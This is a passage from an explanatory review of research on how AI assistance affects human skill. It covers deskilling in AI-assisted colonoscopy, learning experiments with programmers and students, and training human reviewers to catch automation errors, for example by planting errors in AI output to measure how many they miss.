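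Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. The study also left out procedures by novices. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an otherwise favourable editorial, notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. The matching also didn't make the two groups of patients equal. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the unaided group and 0.7% of the AI group. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team attributed this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, since the cancers were too large for AI to have made much difference.

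The Norwegian trial aimed to detect lasting changes in skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

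For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. A fall as steep as Poland's central estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

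Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Alternating might affect doctors' attention, and the effect might fade once they stop using AI for good. Two other differences could matter. Experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. And a measure that ignores polyps under 5 millimetres would miss a decline in detection limited to polyps that small.

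The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI over the same period, and their unaided detection did not decline, so alternation alone cannot explain the Polish fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in Budzyń's study and listed seasonal variation and changes in the patients among the possible explanations. The Polish result justifies watching for a decline elsewhere, but it is too weak to estimate how much skill doctors lose.

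### Detection with the AI switched on

In randomised trials, doctors generally find more adenomas while AI is running. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. The benefit is less consistent in everyday practice and among endoscopists who already find many adenomas. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, found no significant gain in adenoma detection among experienced endoscopists. A trial of 1,373 people, reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* (2025), found detection rates of 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without.

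AI can improve detection while it is on even if doctors detect less without it than they used to. The trials compare aided and unaided procedures over the same period, whereas Budzyń and colleagues compare unaided procedures before and after doctors began using AI. In Poland, detection in the second period was 2.9 points higher with the AI than without it. That is the direction the trials would predict, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Both rates were still below the rate before AI was introduced.

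Budzyń and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that earlier trials could have exaggerated the benefit of AI if the doctors in their unaided arms were also using AI on other patients, because those doctors' detection might already have dropped. The Polish fall of six points is three-quarters of the eight-point gain in the meta-analysis, so the exaggeration could be large. The Polish data can't show whether this happened. As Zhou says, one would have to check each trial to see whether the doctors in the unaided arm had been exposed to AI.

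Finding more adenomas also matters only if it leads to less bowel cancer or fewer deaths from it. Many of the extra ones are tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that AI achieves either. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against these programs in 2025. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried one for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. A hospital that gets no benefit from a tool can stop using it and so avoid the risk of deskilling.

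### What hospitals propose and what they have tested

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills. *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, cites an industry survey with a similar figure of nearly 75%. These surveys measure worry, and doctors would have difficulty noticing an actual decline. The Polish doctors averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the second period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate.

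Mori told Lenharo that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now", but several measures are available, and some hospitals have adopted their own.

Regular sessions without AI are the most popular proposal. Van de Sande and colleagues call for scheduled "AI-off practice", either in routine work or on a simulator. Two Israeli gastroenterologists, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, want such sessions for trainees. Doctors in London and flight-safety experts at Lufthansa borrowed the idea from aviation. They recommend a minimum amount of unaided practice, simulated AI failures and unannounced breaks from the AI to see how clinicians cope, according to *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (Ophthalmology Times, 2026).

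No trial has compared doctors who had AI-free sessions with doctors who did not, but the colonoscopy studies give some indirect evidence. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still performed 47% of the study's procedures without it. If their decline was real, working unaided about half the time did not prevent it, and an occasional AI-free afternoon would probably help even less. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI and did not decline, so alternation may help in some conditions. Sessions might work better if doctors got feedback on what they had missed, which ordinary unaided work seldom provides.

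Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit results with and without AI separately. This is feasible in colonoscopy, where many clinics already monitor detection rates, and it would have revealed the Polish fall to the centres. It works poorly for individual doctors, because each does too few procedures. By a standard calculation, one doctor would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies before the AI and 800 after for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Hospitals would have to pool doctors' results or wait years. They would also have to keep the AI off some of the time to get enough unaided procedures. Researchers have used this kind of tracking to look for deskilling, but they have not tested whether it prevents deskilling.

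A third approach is for doctors to reach their own view before they consult the AI. Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, told the AAMC, "Do the work first, consult AI second." That is easy enough with a scan or a written case, but a colonoscopy program marks the picture as the doctor looks at it, so the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice. In *Usefulness of AI-Equipped Endoscopy for Detecting Colorectal Adenoma during Colonoscopy Screening* (2023), endoscopists examined each segment of the bowel in 100 patients, first without AI and then again with it. The study tested whether the AI helped them find more adenomas, though a second look may find more even without AI. It did not test whether looking first without AI preserves skill.

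Some hospitals have rules on AI use that aim to protect skill formation. The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to perform a task themselves before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. No trial has tested whether such rules work. They would not have stopped the decline reported in Poland, because all 19 doctors could perform colonoscopies without AI long before it arrived.

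It is unclear whether colonoscopy trainees need this protection. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and covered only six people. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026), a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, found that AI helps trainees while it is on, and identified its effect on their later unaided work as the priority question for research. Randomised studies of learning with AI have mainly involved programmers and students.

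### The case for letting some skills go

All these measures assume that the skill is worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, questioned this at a conference covered by Tanner (2026) in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. He recalled worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade said, they no longer need to, because they can deal with many of those complications using the newer techniques. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, made a similar point to the AAMC about no longer being able to read a map.

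Chehade's example holds only because surgeons could eventually use the new technique to treat its own complications. Until then, a patient with a serious complication still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. Wachter adds that doctors must stay sharp because AI tools are not always available, and Eric Poon of Duke Health, speaking at the same conference as Chehade, said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is not there. Van de Sande and colleagues expect doctors who use AI to practise some parts of the task less and focus more on others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall to the camera. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need if the AI is missing, degraded or misleading.

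A hospital can therefore let a skill decline if it has a dependable backup for when the AI is unavailable and another way to catch the AI's mistakes. A second AI system or a colleague who has kept the skill might be enough for some tasks. In colonoscopy, the doctor is usually the only other observer and has to decide on the spot whether an unmarked patch of bowel is normal. Letting the skill decline would also make sense only if doctors with AI did at least as well as they used to do alone. Doctors at the Polish centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The drop may be due to chance or to differences between the patients, but it gives those centres no reason to think they can do without the doctors' own ability to find adenomas.

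## Programmers and students who learn with an AI assistant

The colonoscopy studies were mainly about deskilling. AI's effect on skill formation is easier to study by experiment, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn something new with or without AI, then test everyone without it on the same day.

### Software engineers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, with 52 programmers who used the language Python at least once a week. Shen worked on it as a fellow at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Tamkin works there. The programmers had to complete two short programs with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could.

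Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its limits hardly matter here because it could write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took, without AI, a quiz on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding bugs.

The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way the gap is large, at 0.74 standard deviations, which means the average programmer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out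 of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

The two groups differed most on the debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors while they worked, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and fixing them plausibly taught the ideas that the quiz tested, which would help explain the difference. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

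More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but some of these subgroups were tiny. General experience apparently did not make up for missed practice with the new library.

Employers who plan to schedule work without AI may find that some people use it despite the rule. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after the researchers gave stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then recruited people elsewhere and checked their screen recordings.

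### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings of the AI group and sorted people by what they asked for and how often.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
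| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, almost the same as the group without AI. The twelve in the last three averaged about 33%. Even the better ways of using AI therefore seem to have preserved learning rather than increased it. Two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result did not score low. People who retyped the AI's code scored no better than those who pasted it.

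People chose these ways of working themselves, and the groups are very small. A programmer who asks about concepts may be more curious or more able than one who asks for the finished code, and might have scored higher even without AI. For this reason, Anthropic draws no causal conclusion from the patterns. The experiment shows that access to the assistant lowered scores on average, but not that switching from asking for code to asking about concepts would help a person learn more.

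### Performance and persistence after the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary adults in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had been given the solutions, so these participants could get a correct answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

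Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and they knew wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows results on the last three problems, when nobody could use AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group / control | Effect size | Skipped, AI group / control | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
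| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

(The effect sizes are in standard deviations.)

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably already stronger. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was introduced. The drop in problems solved was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people do worse after losing the AI is therefore stronger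 than the evidence that they give up sooner, though the reading experiment found both.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people how they had used the AI. Those who mainly got answers from it (61%) later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification (27%) solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. These groups had all done about equally well on the earlier test.

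The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI at all, are a reason for caution about this seemingly good evidence for hints. They solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had help from AI. Most likely, more able or more determined people chose to ignore the AI, and the opening test of three easy fractions was too crude to reveal this. If so, the people who asked only for hints may also have been stronger from the start.

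### Time spent reasoning alone

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured how long people thought before asking for help. The 124 participants solved logic puzzles in which they used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone at first, then for twenty minutes with or without help, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help revealed the position of one object but deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

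Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave only weak results. From the first phase to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. This is the order we would expect if cheap help reduces learning, but differences this size could well be due to chance. By the end, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had used cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had worked without AI.

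Wu and colleagues then modelled each person's gain in ability using their initial ability and their "solo share", the fraction of the time on a puzzle that they worked before first asking for help, averaged over the puzzles in the middle phase. People with a higher solo share gained more (coefficient 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). For an average participant, one more minute of independent work out of the twenty was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy later and 2.5% faster answers. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests for help, they found no relation to gain (coefficient 0.0004, 95% interval −0.122 to 0.124).

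On this evidence, someone who asks often after trying hard may learn as much as someone who rarely asks. But the interval for solo share barely excludes zero, and people mostly chose how long to think before asking. Wu and colleagues call the result an association. It agrees with what Shen and Tamkin saw in their recordings, but confirming it would require an experiment that makes some people wait or try first.

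### Hints in place of answers

A school experiment comes closer, because the researchers assigned the type of help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each class practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutor that gave hints and was based on the same model, or only books and notes.

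During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI. The tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI, which averaged 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated difference was −0.004, with a margin of error from about 9% lower to about 7% higher. The tutor therefore removed most or all of the harm seen with the plain chatbot, but the gain in practice scores did not carry over to the exam.

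The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the tutor's instructions. The model had to ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck, and to withhold help until they did. It then had to give as little information as possible at first, add more if the student still struggled, and never give the full solution. Teachers supplied the correct answer to each problem, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

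The tutor thus differed from the chatbot in accuracy as well as in giving hints. When the researchers asked the chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes don't seem to have done the harm by teaching students the wrong method, because students did no worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where its reasoning was most often wrong. Liu and colleagues later found a loss even though their AI had the correct answers. Accurate answers can evidently do harm too, probably because people who receive them get less practice, so the far greater accuracy of today's models may not prevent the loss.

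Students who had used the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged their learning more accurately. Those who had used AI reported learning less, and some said they had been lazy. Learners' own impressions are still a poor guide to whether the AI is helping them learn, and so is the quality of the work they produce with it.

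Other studies suggest that hints may improve learning as well as prevent harm. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people practised mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group learned more than the group with no help, and about as much as the group with tutors' hints. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided AI help, unrestricted AI and no AI in an undergraduate statistics course. On the last of three unaided quizzes, the guided group scored 23 points higher than the group without AI (95% interval 5 to 39), but this was the largest gap of the three quizzes and the comparison was exploratory. On the final exam, the guided group scored about 14 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

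Unrestricted AI does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. Fan points out that in all these experiments, researchers assigned people an assistant or a type of assistant, but did not assign how much of the thinking people did themselves. The results fit well with the idea that learning depends on how much of the thinking people do, but this remains unproven.

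### Getting learners to try first

The studies all suggest that learners should attempt the task before asking the AI, ask for a hint before an answer, and ask about the concepts rather than for the finished work. Getting people to follow this advice is difficult. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), about a third of the participants studying game theory took an AI answer to the first problem before making a serious attempt of their own, and more than 80% did so by the final problem. Four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers similarly went from asking the AI questions to having it do the coding.

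A tutor that withholds answers removes the temptation only if learners have no other chatbot. In the Turkish school, teachers and staff watched the classes to make sure students opened nothing else. Employers can rarely do that. Withholding answers may also discourage weaker learners, according to earlier work cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026).

Maier and colleagues therefore tried to change what people ask for. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions, some with an AI assistant, and then took a test without AI. The assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer to anyone who explicitly asked. Between problems, some of the people using it saw how much help they had requested so far and what this meant for their skills, and were prompted to reflect on their understanding. This feedback cut the odds of asking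 for a complete answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and improved performance on the later test (odds ratio 1.51).

Others could earn ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, five if they had used an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full solution. The researchers found no sign that these points changed what people asked for or how well they did on the test. For an employer, telling trainees how they have been using the AI looks more promising than scoring them on it, and it leaves the full answer available when the work is urgent. It is unclear whether people would still read such messages after a few weeks.

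Learners can also get too little help. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students. Students who received only prompts to reflect on their work often failed to turn these into changes. Those who also received direct advice revised their work more often, so a tutor for beginners probably has to give both.

Some interfaces delay the AI's answer to improve the user's immediate decision rather than to build skill. Such a delay may help a doctor judge a scan without teaching the doctor anything, so designers have to test for learning separately.

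### Longer use and experienced workers

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less and usually tested participants immediately afterwards. Studies with later tests suggest that the loss can last. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with ChatGPT and 26 who did not. Just after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT group accurately recalled a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. In a later quiz, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. However, the students without AI spent almost twice as long on one of the tasks, and remembering a line of code does not show that a student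 can program.

The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests and practice, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records suggested reliance on AI improved more slowly. There was no such link among users on the rosters of two major international student contests, possibly because people who let AI replace their practice do not qualify for contests that ban it. The records cannot show whether AI slowed anyone's improvement or whether slow improvement led people to use AI.

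Experienced professionals at work remain largely unstudied. Many of Shen and Tamkin's participants had programmed for years, but they were beginners with Trio, and they received a flat fee to learn a library they did not need for their jobs. They also used a chat assistant, and some spent several minutes composing a single question, which may have helped them understand the task. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents, which write and run code with little human input. Their experiment did not test this prediction, but it is reasonable, and it is worrying because so much programming is now done with agents.

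### Catching the AI's errors

These experiments measured only indirectly whether people can tell when an AI is wrong. The closest measure was Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions, where programmers who had learned with AI trailed the others by the widest margin. This suggests they may be worse at checking an AI's code, but people answering a quiz question about a bug already know there is one to find.

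The Turkish students saw real AI errors. They knew arithmetic well, so if they had been checking the chatbot's solutions, they should have caught its calculation errors more easily than its flawed reasoning. Yet both kinds of error lowered their practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests that many students copied its answers. Bastani and colleagues did not test whether students who had practised with hints, or without AI, were better at spotting such errors. To find out, researchers would have to teach people in these different ways and then have them all review AI answers without telling them which were wrong.

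## Training people on the machine's errors

The easiest way to prepare people for a machine's mistakes is to warn them that it makes some. A trainer can also let them experience those mistakes before anything depends on catching them. Psychologists in Berlin compared the two methods long before chatbots became common. Experience worked better than a warning, but only for the kind of mistake people had experienced.

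### A warning compared with experience

Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had 24 people supervise a simulated process plant with an automated aid that detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. During training, some participants received false diagnoses from the aid, while the others were only told that it might fail. In a later test, those who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Some participants still followed its false advice, and they tended to be the ones who checked least.

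The extra checking did not extend to the aid's other functions. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that people who had learned to doubt the diagnoses checked the plant no more often than the others while the aid reported no faults, so they could still have missed a fault that the aid failed to detect.

Bahner and her co-authors therefore ran a second experiment with that kind of failure, using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The results cover 23 engineering students. On the first day, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand, so they knew how to work without the aid. On the second day, they trained with it on ten faults. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten faults,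 and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had caught.

All the students then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. To check the aid, students had to click on a hidden reading to show it for ten seconds, so the experimenters knew which readings each student had looked at.

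| | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Four out of five students overlooked the first silent fault, although they had heard the warning that same day. After that failure, they did about as well as the students who had met missed alarms in training. The training therefore helped mainly by letting the first failure happen when it could do no damage. Because every student heard the warning, the experiment cannot show whether a warning is better than none.

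Experiencing missed alarms did not help the students catch the false diagnosis. They seem to have judged each function of the aid separately, which is sensible, but it means a course has to include every important kind of failure. Casner's team suspected a similar problem among airline pilots, whose simulator practice may cover only a few familiar faults. A chatbot can invent a source, leave out a fact or make an arithmetic error. If the Berlin result also applies to chatbots, reviewers who have practised spotting invented sources may check the arithmetic no more carefully than before.

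People who check more can also still miss the errors. Of the students who accepted the false diagnosis, a fifth had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes the same "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and reports that exposure to failures, training about the bias and prompts to verify have all had little success. In 2010 Manzey and Raja Parasuraman concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which training reduced some lapses without eliminating them. But both experiments were small, and in the second the test came straight after the training, so it could not show whether people would still check after the aid had worked perfectly for months.

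### Why people miss rare targets

The effect will probably fade, because errors are much rarer at work than in a course. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which people searched pictures somewhat like the ones airport screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people become quicker to stop searching each time they correctly answer that nothing is there, until they give up before they would normally have found a target.

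Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were slips of the hand. They had 20 people look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, people missed 31% of the tools, but those who could press a key to correct their last answer missed only 10%. This easy remedy may not be enough for harder searches. The searches in this study took less than three seconds on average, and Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that a chance to correct or confirm the answer did not remove the effect in more difficult ones. Checking a diagnosis or a legal summary is presumably more like a difficult search.

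Warnings did not help much here either. Fleck and Mitroff told all participants that targets would usually be rare and urged them to resist answering "absent" automatically. Those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of targets. Wolfe writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that we have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this behaviour.

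Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. They spread these over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers missed during normal work.

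The laboratory session differed from the clinic in more than the frequency of cancer, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. Tests of oversight can therefore underestimate how many errors people miss at work. A hospital that had tested these radiologists only in the laboratory would have expected them to miss fewer than half as many cancers as they did in the clinic.

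People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-search game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI's errors might be fairly common overall but fall into a dozen kinds, each of them rare. Reviewers could therefore become good at catching its usual mistakes and still miss an unusual one.

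### Fake bombs in real luggage

If people search better when targets are common, employers can plant fake ones. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned proposals to insert artificial signals into the work of radar monitors and factory inspectors. Airports now do this routinely under the name threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it.

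The screener then finds out whether the answer was right. A message appears when they miss a planted image, find one, or raise an alarm on a bag without one (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, because real bombs are very rare. Each screener also gets a score based on the planted images. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners whose score falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

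Laboratory studies give mixed support to the idea that planted targets improve the search itself. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the rare-target effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Chen and Howe explain that people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which had a target, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 bags, half of which had a target. Their miss rate on the rare targets fell to about the level for frequent ones, but they raised more false alarms.

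A rise in false alarms suggests that people had become more willing to say "yes" (a shift in what psychologists call the criterion), but not necessarily better at telling a threat from a harmless object (sensitivity). Later studies of baggage screeners and of laboratory staff who check for cervical cancer found that bursts also improved sensitivity. However, the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

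Chen and Howe therefore planted targets throughout the task, raising their frequency from 4% to 44%. They compared this with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram, and kept the number of images per person about equal. The participants were young adults with no medical training, who searched for letters or blurred discs. They took longer to decide that an image contained no target when targets had been planted (22.8 seconds instead of 13.5 in the letter search). They also found more targets and raised more false alarms, but the evidence that sensitivity improved was weak in both experiments. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

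That result counts against replacing a second reader with planted targets. It is less relevant when one person reviews AI output without a second reader. If missing an error does far more harm than rechecking a correct answer, making the reviewer readier to raise an alarm may be worthwhile even if sensitivity stays the same.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

The case for using planted errors to measure reviewers' performance is stronger. An employer seldom knows how many real errors a reviewer has missed, because nobody reported them at the time. An employer who plants errors knows where they are and can count how many the reviewer missed.

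In an invented example, a company uses AI to draft letters to customers, and an employee checks them. Over several months the company plants 200 errors in the drafts, and the employee misses 30, so the estimated miss rate is 30/200, or 15%. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. Doubling it gives a margin of about 5 points, so the true miss rate for errors like these probably lies between 10% and 20%. If the AI itself made 400 similar errors in that time, about 60 would have reached customers. With only 50 planted errors, the margin would be about 10 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

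Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise, but planting too many can change how the employee checks. Suppose the employee reads 20,000 letters and the AI makes mistakes in 1% of them. Two hundred planted errors would raise the share of letters with an error to about 2%, which probably wouldn't change the employee's behaviour much. Ten thousand would give a very precise estimate of how well the employee checks when half the letters are wrong, and the results from Evans's radiologists show how misleading that could be. The company also has to count false alarms, because an employee who rejected every letter would catch every planted error. It also needs a reliable way to remove planted errors from approved letters before sending them.

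All this assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested that assumption at a European airport by having 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the picture looked wrong (for example, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe) or because they thought no terrorist would put the object there. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into a bag.

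Screeners at this airport found 88% of planted images, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think the screeners would find a smaller share of real threats, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The researchers trust the scores more for comparing screeners with each other, because screeners who find more planted images also do better on a certification test. Scores on planted images also predicted who would find real prohibited items that people tried to carry through a checkpoint in 1,184 covert tests of 474 screeners.

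Planting realistic errors in AI output could be harder still. If someone changes one number in a correct report, the rest of the report may contradict it, whereas an AI that gets a number wrong may build the rest of its argument on that number. A reviewer could learn to look for contradictions and score well on planted errors while missing the AI's own. The best training material is probably real mistakes by the same AI, although any collection of them would leave out those that nobody discovered. Evans and colleagues did something similar when they included mammograms on which radiologists had originally overlooked a cancer that was visible in hindsight.

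### Physicians who had taken an AI course

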